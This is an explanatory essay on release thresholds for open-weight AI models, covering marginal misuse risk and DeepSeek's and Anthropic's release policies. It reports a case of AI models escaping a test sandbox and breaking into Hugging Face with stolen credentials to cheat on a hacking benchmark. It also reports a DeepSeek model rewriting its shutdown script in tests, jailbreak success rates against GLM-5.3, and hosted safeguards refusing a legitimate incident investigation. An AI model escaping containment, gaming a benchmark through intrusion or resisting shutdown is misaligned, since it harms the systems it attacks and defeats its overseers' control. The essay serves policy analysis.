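# Release Thresholds for AI Models When the Added Misuse Risk Is Uncertain

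## What is marginal misuse risk, and what does a release threshold do?

A release threshold is the level of danger above which an AI developer restricts who can use a model, or in what form. Danger here means deliberate misuse, where a person uses the model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into computer systems. Several large developers have published rules of this kind. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes its models free to download, published one in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

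These rules matter most for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and people send requests to the model through an app or a programming interface (API).

### What a developer gives up with the weights

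The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, lists seven levels of model release, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through a single application, as with the image generator Midjourney. The third is an API, which lets outsiders build the model into their own software, and the fourth is an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. At the fifth, users can download the model's weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight models of this kind. The sixth level adds the training data and code, with licence restrictions, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

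Making the weights downloadable is the release step that matters most for misuse. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer that hosts its model can update the filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off an account or shut the service down. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine.

The developer also cannot take back weights that someone has downloaded. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think hinders casual users, but anyone who kept the files can post them again. Limits on who may download a model are also hard to enforce. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights leaked in March 2023 despite the company's restrictions on users. A developer that hosts a model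 without releasing its weights can still publish them at any later time.

A hosted service can screen requests and answers with software separate from the model, but people who download the weights don't get that software either. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) makes this point about DeepSeek's models. The downloaded model keeps its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but further training can remove that habit. DeepSeek therefore assesses its hosted service and its downloads separately, and when it tests a model it may publish, it leaves out the service's safeguards.

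Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. People can rent such hardware, though, and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the misuse risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

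The practice of holding weights back while checking for misuse goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from a version with 124 million parameters up to one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays between sizes left time to study risks and benefits. In August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company planned to publish the largest version within months unless its partners' findings or actual misuse changed that plan. It released the model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites, among other reasons, that readers rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, which was already public.

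### The risk that a release adds

That comparison with the next size down is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stated the idea most fully five years later. They use "marginal misuse risk" to mean the amount by which an open model raises the risk of intentional misuse above what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen may look alarming in a demonstration but add little risk if the same facts are easy to find with a web search.

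Their method for assessing it has six steps, and they try it out on software that finds security holes automatically.

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. In their example the attackers range from lone hackers to teams that work for a state.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to cover them all.
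3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections, search their own systems with similar tools and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that a hosted service would reliably catch such use, since looking for flaws is often legitimate work.
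5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever risk is new. Language models had already extended the reach of a widely used bug-finding program, so defenders stood to gain as well.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same six steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Open models let people without technical skill make such images of a specific person, often on an ordinary phone or laptop, and victims had already been harmed.

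An estimate of marginal risk should include its date. The cybersecurity finding described the models of early 2024, and the sixth step is where it is now most out of date. Zhang reports that by 2026 Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns, and that early polling of experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

The fourth step also leaves a choice open. An assessor can compare an open release with the world as it stands, or with a hosted release of the same model. The comparison with a hosted release isolates what publishing the weights contributes, but it depends on how good the hosted safeguards really are, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe by nature. (The choice of baseline has larger consequences over a long series of releases.)

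They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show on its own that open models had raised the risk, not that the studies were wrong. They also acknowledge that their method cannot weigh added risk against the benefits of openness, leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. The method assesses the added risk, but to decide whether to release a model, a developer also needs a limit on that risk.

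### Three kinds of limit

Developers and regulators have set limits on three different quantities, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can easily measure training compute and predict it before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because a small model may have a harmful skill that a much larger one lacks. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

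A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Testers can check for abilities more easily than they can estimate harm, and capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' policies, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But an ability is only a proxy for risk. The amount of harm depends on how many people would try to cause it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

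A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limits such as a maximum percentage-point increase in the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage.

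Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds but worse for making decisions in practice, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They advise developers to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could cause harm and work out which abilities would push risk over that limit. The developer then tests for those abilities. This approach seems right for now, though the resulting capability threshold can be no better than the reasoning behind it. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and seldom asked how likely that was.

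A threshold also needs a consequence, usually a conditional promise that if a model can do X, then safeguard Y or restriction Z applies. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) gives an example in which a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model. Because tests are imperfect, the promise can take effect when a model comes near the dangerous ability, which leaves a safety margin for errors in the estimate.

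Publishing the weights of such a model would violate both parts of the requirement, because anyone could obtain them and anyone with some skill could train the refusals away. For open weights, a rule like this therefore usually means not publishing, unless the developer finds a safeguard that survives modification. DeepSeek's policy is looser. It compares each model with existing ones, separately for each area of risk. If a model falls short of the strongest open-weight model, the company can release it after the ordinary safety assessments. If it reaches the global frontier, release depends on a judgement about risk, and the company must document that the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards that will actually apply) is far enough below its red lines.

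### The same estimate under different rules

Suppose an attempt at a certain attack succeeds 1.0% of the time with existing tools, and 1.2% of the time when the attacker also has the new model's weights. The added risk is 0.2 percentage points, a 20% increase over the risk with existing tools. A developer that caps total risk at 1.5% could release the model, but one that caps added risk at 0.1 points could not, even if they agree about the evidence. A capability threshold in the Carnegie form would probably also permit the release, since few people would call 1.2% a substantial chance.

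Now suppose the developer hosts the model and uses filters that hold the success rate to 1.05%. The added risk falls to 0.05 percentage points, so even the stricter rule permits hosted access to a model that it would not allow people to download.

The risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack. If 50 people try each year, the rates of 1.0% and 1.2% imply 0.5 and 0.6 expected successful attacks a year, a difference of 0.1. If the model's release also leads ten more people to try, the expected number with the model rises to 0.72 and the difference to 0.22. A limit on the success rate per attempt would not account for the extra attempts.

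### When a changed decision is still consistent

A release policy is consistent if access does not widen when the estimated residual risk rises and the benefits do not. Even a developer that publishes everything, or one that publishes nothing, passes this test, because it covers only how access changes and not where the limit should be. The test is still useful because an outsider can apply it without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

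Suppose the developer in the example has a limit of 0.1 points and withholds the weights, then a year later publishes those of a more capable model. The developer may have reversed its position, but the second decision may also be consistent with the first. A better experiment might have put the added risk at 0.08 points. The safeguards may have improved, for instance because the developer removed hazardous material from the training data, a protection that remains when the weights are published. The benefits may have grown, if defenders now badly need a model that they can run on their own machines.

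The baseline may also have risen. If other companies' releases have raised the success rate with existing tools to 1.25%, a model that raises it to 1.3% adds only 0.05 percentage points. By the developer's chosen measure, the risk of publishing has fallen, even though attacks now succeed more often than when the developer decided not to publish.

The hardest change to judge is a change in the rule itself. If a developer raises its limit from 0.1 points to 0.3, each of its release decisions can still comply with the rule in force at the time. Any developer could excuse any release by raising its limit first. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting risk thresholds in advance because companies have strong incentives to decide that an estimate is acceptable once they have seen it. An outsider should therefore check whether the developer announced the new limit, with its reasons, before it knew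 which models would pass.

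## Why make openness depend on a risk threshold?

Few people in this debate want developers to publish every model or none. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary against holding open models back, accepts that some models could be too dangerous to publish. It would allow a restriction where the risk is unacceptable and no measure with fewer downsides would reduce it. The dispute is mostly about whether a developer must show that publishing is safe enough or whoever wants a restriction must show that publishing is dangerous.

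Supporters of thresholds have four main arguments. These rest on different premises, and they don't all support the same rule.

### A mistaken release is permanent

A developer that is unsure of the misuse risk should wait, because it can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. AI Frontiers acknowledges that open models may be impossible to withdraw if someone finds a dangerous capability only after release.

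Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, followed this reasoning in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability but released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.ai could still have withheld the weights.

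The main objection is that delaying a release can do lasting harm, even though the developer can still release the model later. For example, a later release can't undo a break-in that a company suffered during the delay. AI Frontiers also warns that users and businesses may come to rely on a few firms for capable AI, and a later release might not end that reliance.

A defender of thresholds can reply that the worst outcome of releasing a model is worse than the worst outcome of delaying it. The harms of delay usually build up gradually, and the developer can end the delay once they become visible, but it can't end a pandemic that its model helped to start. This reply is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity, where copies of a model last but its targets change as defenders fix their software. Withholding weights also has to achieve something, such as giving the developer time to run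 a test or defenders time to prepare. A developer that has no test planned and gives defenders no help may gain nothing by waiting.

### Downloaded models are easier to misuse

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train away its refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. AI Frontiers also accepts that, other things being equal, the open version of a model is easier to misuse than the closed one.

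A tester could measure how much easier misuse becomes without a provider's guardrails by comparing the same model with and without them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports such a comparison by Concordia AI. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the guardrails and in 12% with them. Nobody was misusing the model in that experiment, but the result shows that a provider's guardrails can make a large difference to a model's behavior.

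The evidence on misuse mostly compares different companies' models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of publishing weights from the weakness of Z.ai's safeguards.

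The gap between the open and the hosted version matters less if the hardest part of an attack is one the model doesn't help with. AI Frontiers notes that banks can hinder attackers by blocking payments, security firms by fixing flaws, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA by controlling what they sell. Its claim in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is out of date for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. By September, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on software by itself.

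Hosted safeguards are also imperfect. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches used the pretence of legitimate defence work to trick models. But if hosted safeguards stop some misuse that a downloaded copy would allow, a developer still has a reason to set a stricter limit for downloads than for its hosted service. DeepSeek's separate approvals for hosting and for publishing weights follow this logic. The argument doesn't settle where either limit should be, and it is weaker if an equally dangerous model is already public.

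### A limit set in advance is harder to bend

Commercial pressure can push a release decision in either direction. A developer that wants people to build on its models gains by publishing them, while one that sells hosted access gains by concluding that open weights are too dangerous. AI Frontiers describes how two American companies moved towards keeping their best models closed. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the leading closed models, and two days later released the stronger GPT-5 without its weights. Meta, long a champion of open models, gave "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable ones. Outsiders can't easily tell from such statements how much safety or revenue influenced the decision, but if the company published a risk threshold beforehand, they can at least compare the decision with it.

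The gpt-oss release also shows how much a company can still decide for itself. Before publishing the model, OpenAI trained it to perform malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous others could make it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues say this approach may seem sensible, but object that the baseline changes as new models come out and that OpenAI made the decision under its own framework, without outside oversight. One company's threshold also doesn't bind its competitors, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

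Critics also worry about false precision. The developer in the earlier example allows at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk. Suppose its experts think a new model could add anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5 points, and the company reports a best guess of 0.08 and publishes the weights. A slightly different assumption would have reversed the decision, yet the company appears to have measured a risk and followed a rule. Under pressure, it could keep the same limit and choose assumptions that produce the result it wants.

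Uncertainty in the risk estimate is a serious problem for a threshold. But a developer without a stated threshold still has to guess what is too dangerous, and it keeps that guess private. The uncertainty is still a problem if a company publishes only its best guess, but if it also publishes the range and its assumptions, critics can say which assumption is wrong.

AI Frontiers instead proposes restricting open models only when the evidence of danger reaches a minimum level of confidence. This guards against bans based on speculation. However, it requires confidence before a restriction but not before a release, so a model that nobody has tested properly would be released by default. The article partly addresses this problem by proposing that, if necessary, developers of the most advanced models be required to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes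 and document their reasons. A developer that did all this would be close to having a threshold, though without a fixed number.

### Models below the limit can be released by default

A threshold may also protect openness, because developers can publish models below a known limit without arguing the case each time. Özcan and colleagues add a political reason: they fear that a single major misuse could turn public opinion and "end openness altogether". They propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems and perhaps, in future, some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes.

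The fear of a backlash has some basis. AI Frontiers says members of Congress have repeatedly proposed allowing open release only for frontier models that the government licenses as low-risk, which would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some models. Still, we can only guess how the public would react to a disaster, and the threshold might not prevent one.

A rule that only covers when to withhold a model also gives no assurance to people who want open models, since a developer can keep a model closed even if its risk is well below the limit. To protect openness, the policy has to make open release the default below that limit. DeepSeek's policy comes closer to this than most, because it begins by committing the company to open-weight development.

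AI Frontiers' deeper complaint is that the threshold tends to be set right at the level of the best models, which keeps users of open models permanently behind. This is a good objection to a rule based on rank, under which a developer holds back its strongest model whether or not it is dangerous. A risk threshold would allow the open release of a leading model if it added little to what attackers can already do. The two rules may still give similar results for some time, because the models that are best at general programming also tend to be good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

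### What people lose when weights stay closed

The case against a strict threshold depends on how valuable open models are. According to AI Frontiers, buyers and regulators can examine an open model for hidden faults before they rely on it, specialists can adapt it to their own field, and nobody has to send private data to the developer. By August 2025 people had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts measure activity rather than benefit, and they include versions with the safeguards removed.

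Open release can also limit the power of AI suppliers. If capable AI becomes indispensable and only a few companies supply it, those companies can set the terms for everyone else, a situation that AI Frontiers calls "digital feudalism". Governments can also restrict access. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers, just as Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. A company or a government can cut off a hosted service, but not a copy on someone's own machine. Open weights are dependable because their release is permanent, which is also why a mistaken release is so harmful. However, open release disperses only the use of a model. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few rich firms may still be able to train the best models, and those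 firms could stop sharing them.

Safety researchers outside the large companies benefit too. With the weights, they can study a model's internal workings and retrain it however they like. Whether this could justify publishing a dangerous model depends on what other risks one is worried about. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 30,000 expected deaths a year, which would outweigh most ordinary benefits. But suppose outside research on the open model also lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by 0.001 percentage points. That saves 80,000 lives in expectation, more than the added pandemic risk would take in two and a half years.

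The weak point of this argument is the second number, because nobody knows how far such research reduces the larger danger, or whether publishing the weights also speeds up the development that creates it. Developers could also get much of the benefit by giving outside researchers deep access to closed models. The argument still implies a limit, though a higher one, because at some level of ability, for instance once a model can do much of the work of designing new pathogens, publishing it could plausibly do more harm than the research would prevent.

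### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their open models. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack. Both Hugging Face and the company whose models carried out the attack have published accounts of it.

OpenAI was testing its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and ran them without the filters that protect its public service. The models had no direct internet access, but they escaped the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions. Using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, they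 ran code on its servers and took the solutions from its database. They did this to cheat on the test, without direction from OpenAI.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew who had attacked it. A malicious dataset had run code on one of its machines, and the intruder had collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, revoked the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked on July 20 for help revoking the credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating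 the same attack.

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done. It first sent them to leading hosted models, which it later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. During that analysis, none of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left the company.

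The headline of Wei (2026), *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, claims more than Hugging Face, which credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis rather than with ending the attack. The analysis was still valuable. Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes software harder to secure. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that defenders are at a disadvantage if safety rules restrict them while attackers can still use capable models.

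Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need stronger models without restrictions, "especially open ones". His company's business depends on open models. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, where it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack and added that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

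Developers could also give vetted defenders access to hosted models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack, and Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommended controlled access over removing the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a defender has to join before it needs the help, and it still has to send sensitive logs to another company. Small teams may never be admitted. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made this point when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control advanced defensive tools.

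The episode is good evidence that open models help defenders, but it provides little evidence about where to set a threshold. GLM-5.2 was not among the strongest models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated its cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. A threshold that stopped only stronger models would have left GLM-5.2 available to both Hugging Face and attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 for advanced security work, while hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get around its restrictions. A delay of some months between the best closed models and their open equivalents can help defenders if they have access to the closed ones in the meantime.

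### Limits on weights and limits on all access

Releasing weights is permanent, and downloaded models escape the developer's safeguards. These two arguments for a threshold apply specifically to weights, so a developer can reasonably host a model that it wouldn't publish. How much more it can host than publish depends on the quality of its safeguards. If attackers can get past the filters most of the time, hosting the model isn't much safer than publishing it, and the developer should restrict hosted access as well. It should also restrict access if the model has an ability so dangerous that even a rare failure of the filters would be unacceptable.

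The argument about commercial pressure applies to every form of access, because a company can rationalize a hosted launch as easily as an open one. It may also apply to use inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test with reduced safeguards, so a threshold for releasing weights would not have prevented the attack.

The hope of protecting openness applies only to the release of weights, and it supports a risk threshold high enough that most models fall below it. It is harder to say whether the benefits to defenders depend on open weights. Vetted hosted access can solve the problem of models refusing defenders' requests, but only a model on the defender's own machines keeps their data private and works without anyone's permission. Concern about concentrated power weighs against restricting either weights or hosted access, including through programmes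 in which the developer chooses who counts as a defender.

Together, these arguments support separate limits for hosted access and for releasing weights, with the stricter limit for weights. The gap between the two limits should reflect how much misuse the hosted safeguards stop, which a developer can find out only by testing the same model with and without those safeguards.

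## What do developers' release policies commit them to now?

Among the large AI developers, DeepSeek has written the most detailed rules for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Anthropic's policy covers weights only as something to protect from theft. OpenAI lists publishing weights among several changes that can call for a new assessment of a model. The companies wrote these policies and can change them.

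### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over an AI system. In each area, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with a set of "frontier reference" models, which ChinaTechNews describes as leading closed models available through an API. It uses the comparison to assign the model one of three levels.

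- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can host them and publish their weights after the ordinary safety assessment.
- L2 models equal or beat the strongest open-weight model but are weaker than the frontier reference models. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to a set of red lines. It must also apply its safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release, and finish testing the model without the hosted service's guardrails. It has to consider releasing the weights in stages, and its ethics committee has to approve explicitly.
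- L3 models equal or beat the frontier reference models. DeepSeek can't publish their weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the residual risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally. The committee has to approve these releases too, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model completes 60% of the tasks on a hacking test and the best closed model completes 80%. If this were the only test, a new DeepSeek model that completed 55% would be L1, one that completed 65% would be L2, and one that completed 80% would be L3. If another company then published the weights of a model that completed 70%, the DeepSeek model at 65% would drop from L2 to L1 even though it hadn't changed.

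DeepSeek competes to make the best open-weight model, so its flagship models will probably often be L2 or higher. For those models, the red lines matter more than the ranking. DeepSeek takes them from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The five red lines cover the four areas, and each depends on where people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. For example, a red line for biology might combine a freely downloadable model, a person without specialist training, and reliable help with making a known pathogen.

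The company also has to judge how likely and how severe each harm is. The fullest account of this step is in 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). For each harm, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek doesn't go ahead with the release. It may pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

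DeepSeek considers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Liu explains that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to from one that does deceive them. This distinction is useful for judging loss of control, but it offers less reassurance about the misuse of open weights, because a user can train a model that refuses harmful requests to comply with them.

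The main gap in the policy is that it doesn't set the size of the L3 margin. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin. A committee could insist on a margin wider than the uncertainty in the estimate or accept almost any margin, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which it had done. They would see only the model card, a public description that accompanies each release. In it, DeepSeek must name the risks it assessed, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give its reasons for publishing.

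The committee has at least seven members, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. That should protect the test results from commercial pressure, but the committee that acts on them includes product and operations staff.

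### The document's removal

DeepSeek posted the 12-page policy summary in the transparency section of its website on December 3, 2026. On December 4, 观察者网 reported that the document was gone and showed screenshots of the page from both days. The news outlet described the policy from copies that social media users had saved.

DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal or restored the document. ChinaTechNews still described the policy on December 5 without mentioning its removal.

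The removal makes it unclear whether DeepSeek is still publicly committed to the policy. If the company published the weights of an L3 model, critics could compare the decision with the saved copies, but DeepSeek could reply that those rules no longer applied. The removal doesn't show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, though. The company may have found an error in the file or posted it before it was ready, and staff could still be following the internal framework that it summarized.

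### Anthropic's own plans and its advice to the industry

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. For each of several dangerous abilities, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic calls the second list "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" and doesn't commit to following them on its own.

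Anthropic's previous policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. It dropped that commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose some of its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

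Two of the thresholds concern people who want to make weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include filters on requests and answers, a continuing search for ways around those filters, and security against theft.

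Under the matching recommendation, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the company's products or steal the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard of proof but doesn't guarantee it. The recommendation also sets no numerical threshold for "significantly." In the earlier example, a model's weights raise an attacker's chance of success from 1.0% to 1.2%, and two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether that rise is significant.

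The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so leading specialists. Anthropic's baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's new release doesn't move the threshold, though it can change a DeepSeek model's level.

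Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the industry differ most at this higher threshold. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. For the industry, it recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

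The policy has no rule on publishing weights. But a developer that must protect a model's weights from theft can hardly publish them, so the industry recommendations, like the Carnegie Endowment's example rule, amount to advice against open release above either weapons threshold.

Anthropic's policy also sets no threshold for hacking ability, even though the company kept Mythos from general release over cybersecurity concerns. The policy allows Anthropic to be more careful than it has promised. But without a stated threshold, outsiders will find it harder to judge whether Anthropic treats its next capable hacking model the same way.

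Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it recommends a reasoned case for safety instead of a fixed score. This is sensible while tests go out of date quickly, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the case. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had become harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The same could happen with the weapons thresholds as models approach them.

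### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report covers the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and make the final decision about releasing or developing models.

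Anthropic has to meet extra requirements if it finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to the risk from other companies. It has to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic separately promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small.

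If the argument from marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have to approve the report. The trust is a separate body that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. The two executives therefore can't accept the argument on their own, which is a useful check because "someone else would do it anyway" is easy to argue under commercial pressure.

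But the check depends on what counts as a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and is one of the two people whose approval is enough if the role is minor. It's also unclear how the requirement applies to a model launched between Risk Reports. Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it launches a significantly more capable model, but the rule on board approval refers only to Risk Reports.

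### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains promises that depend on what other developers do. Its two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress in AI research.

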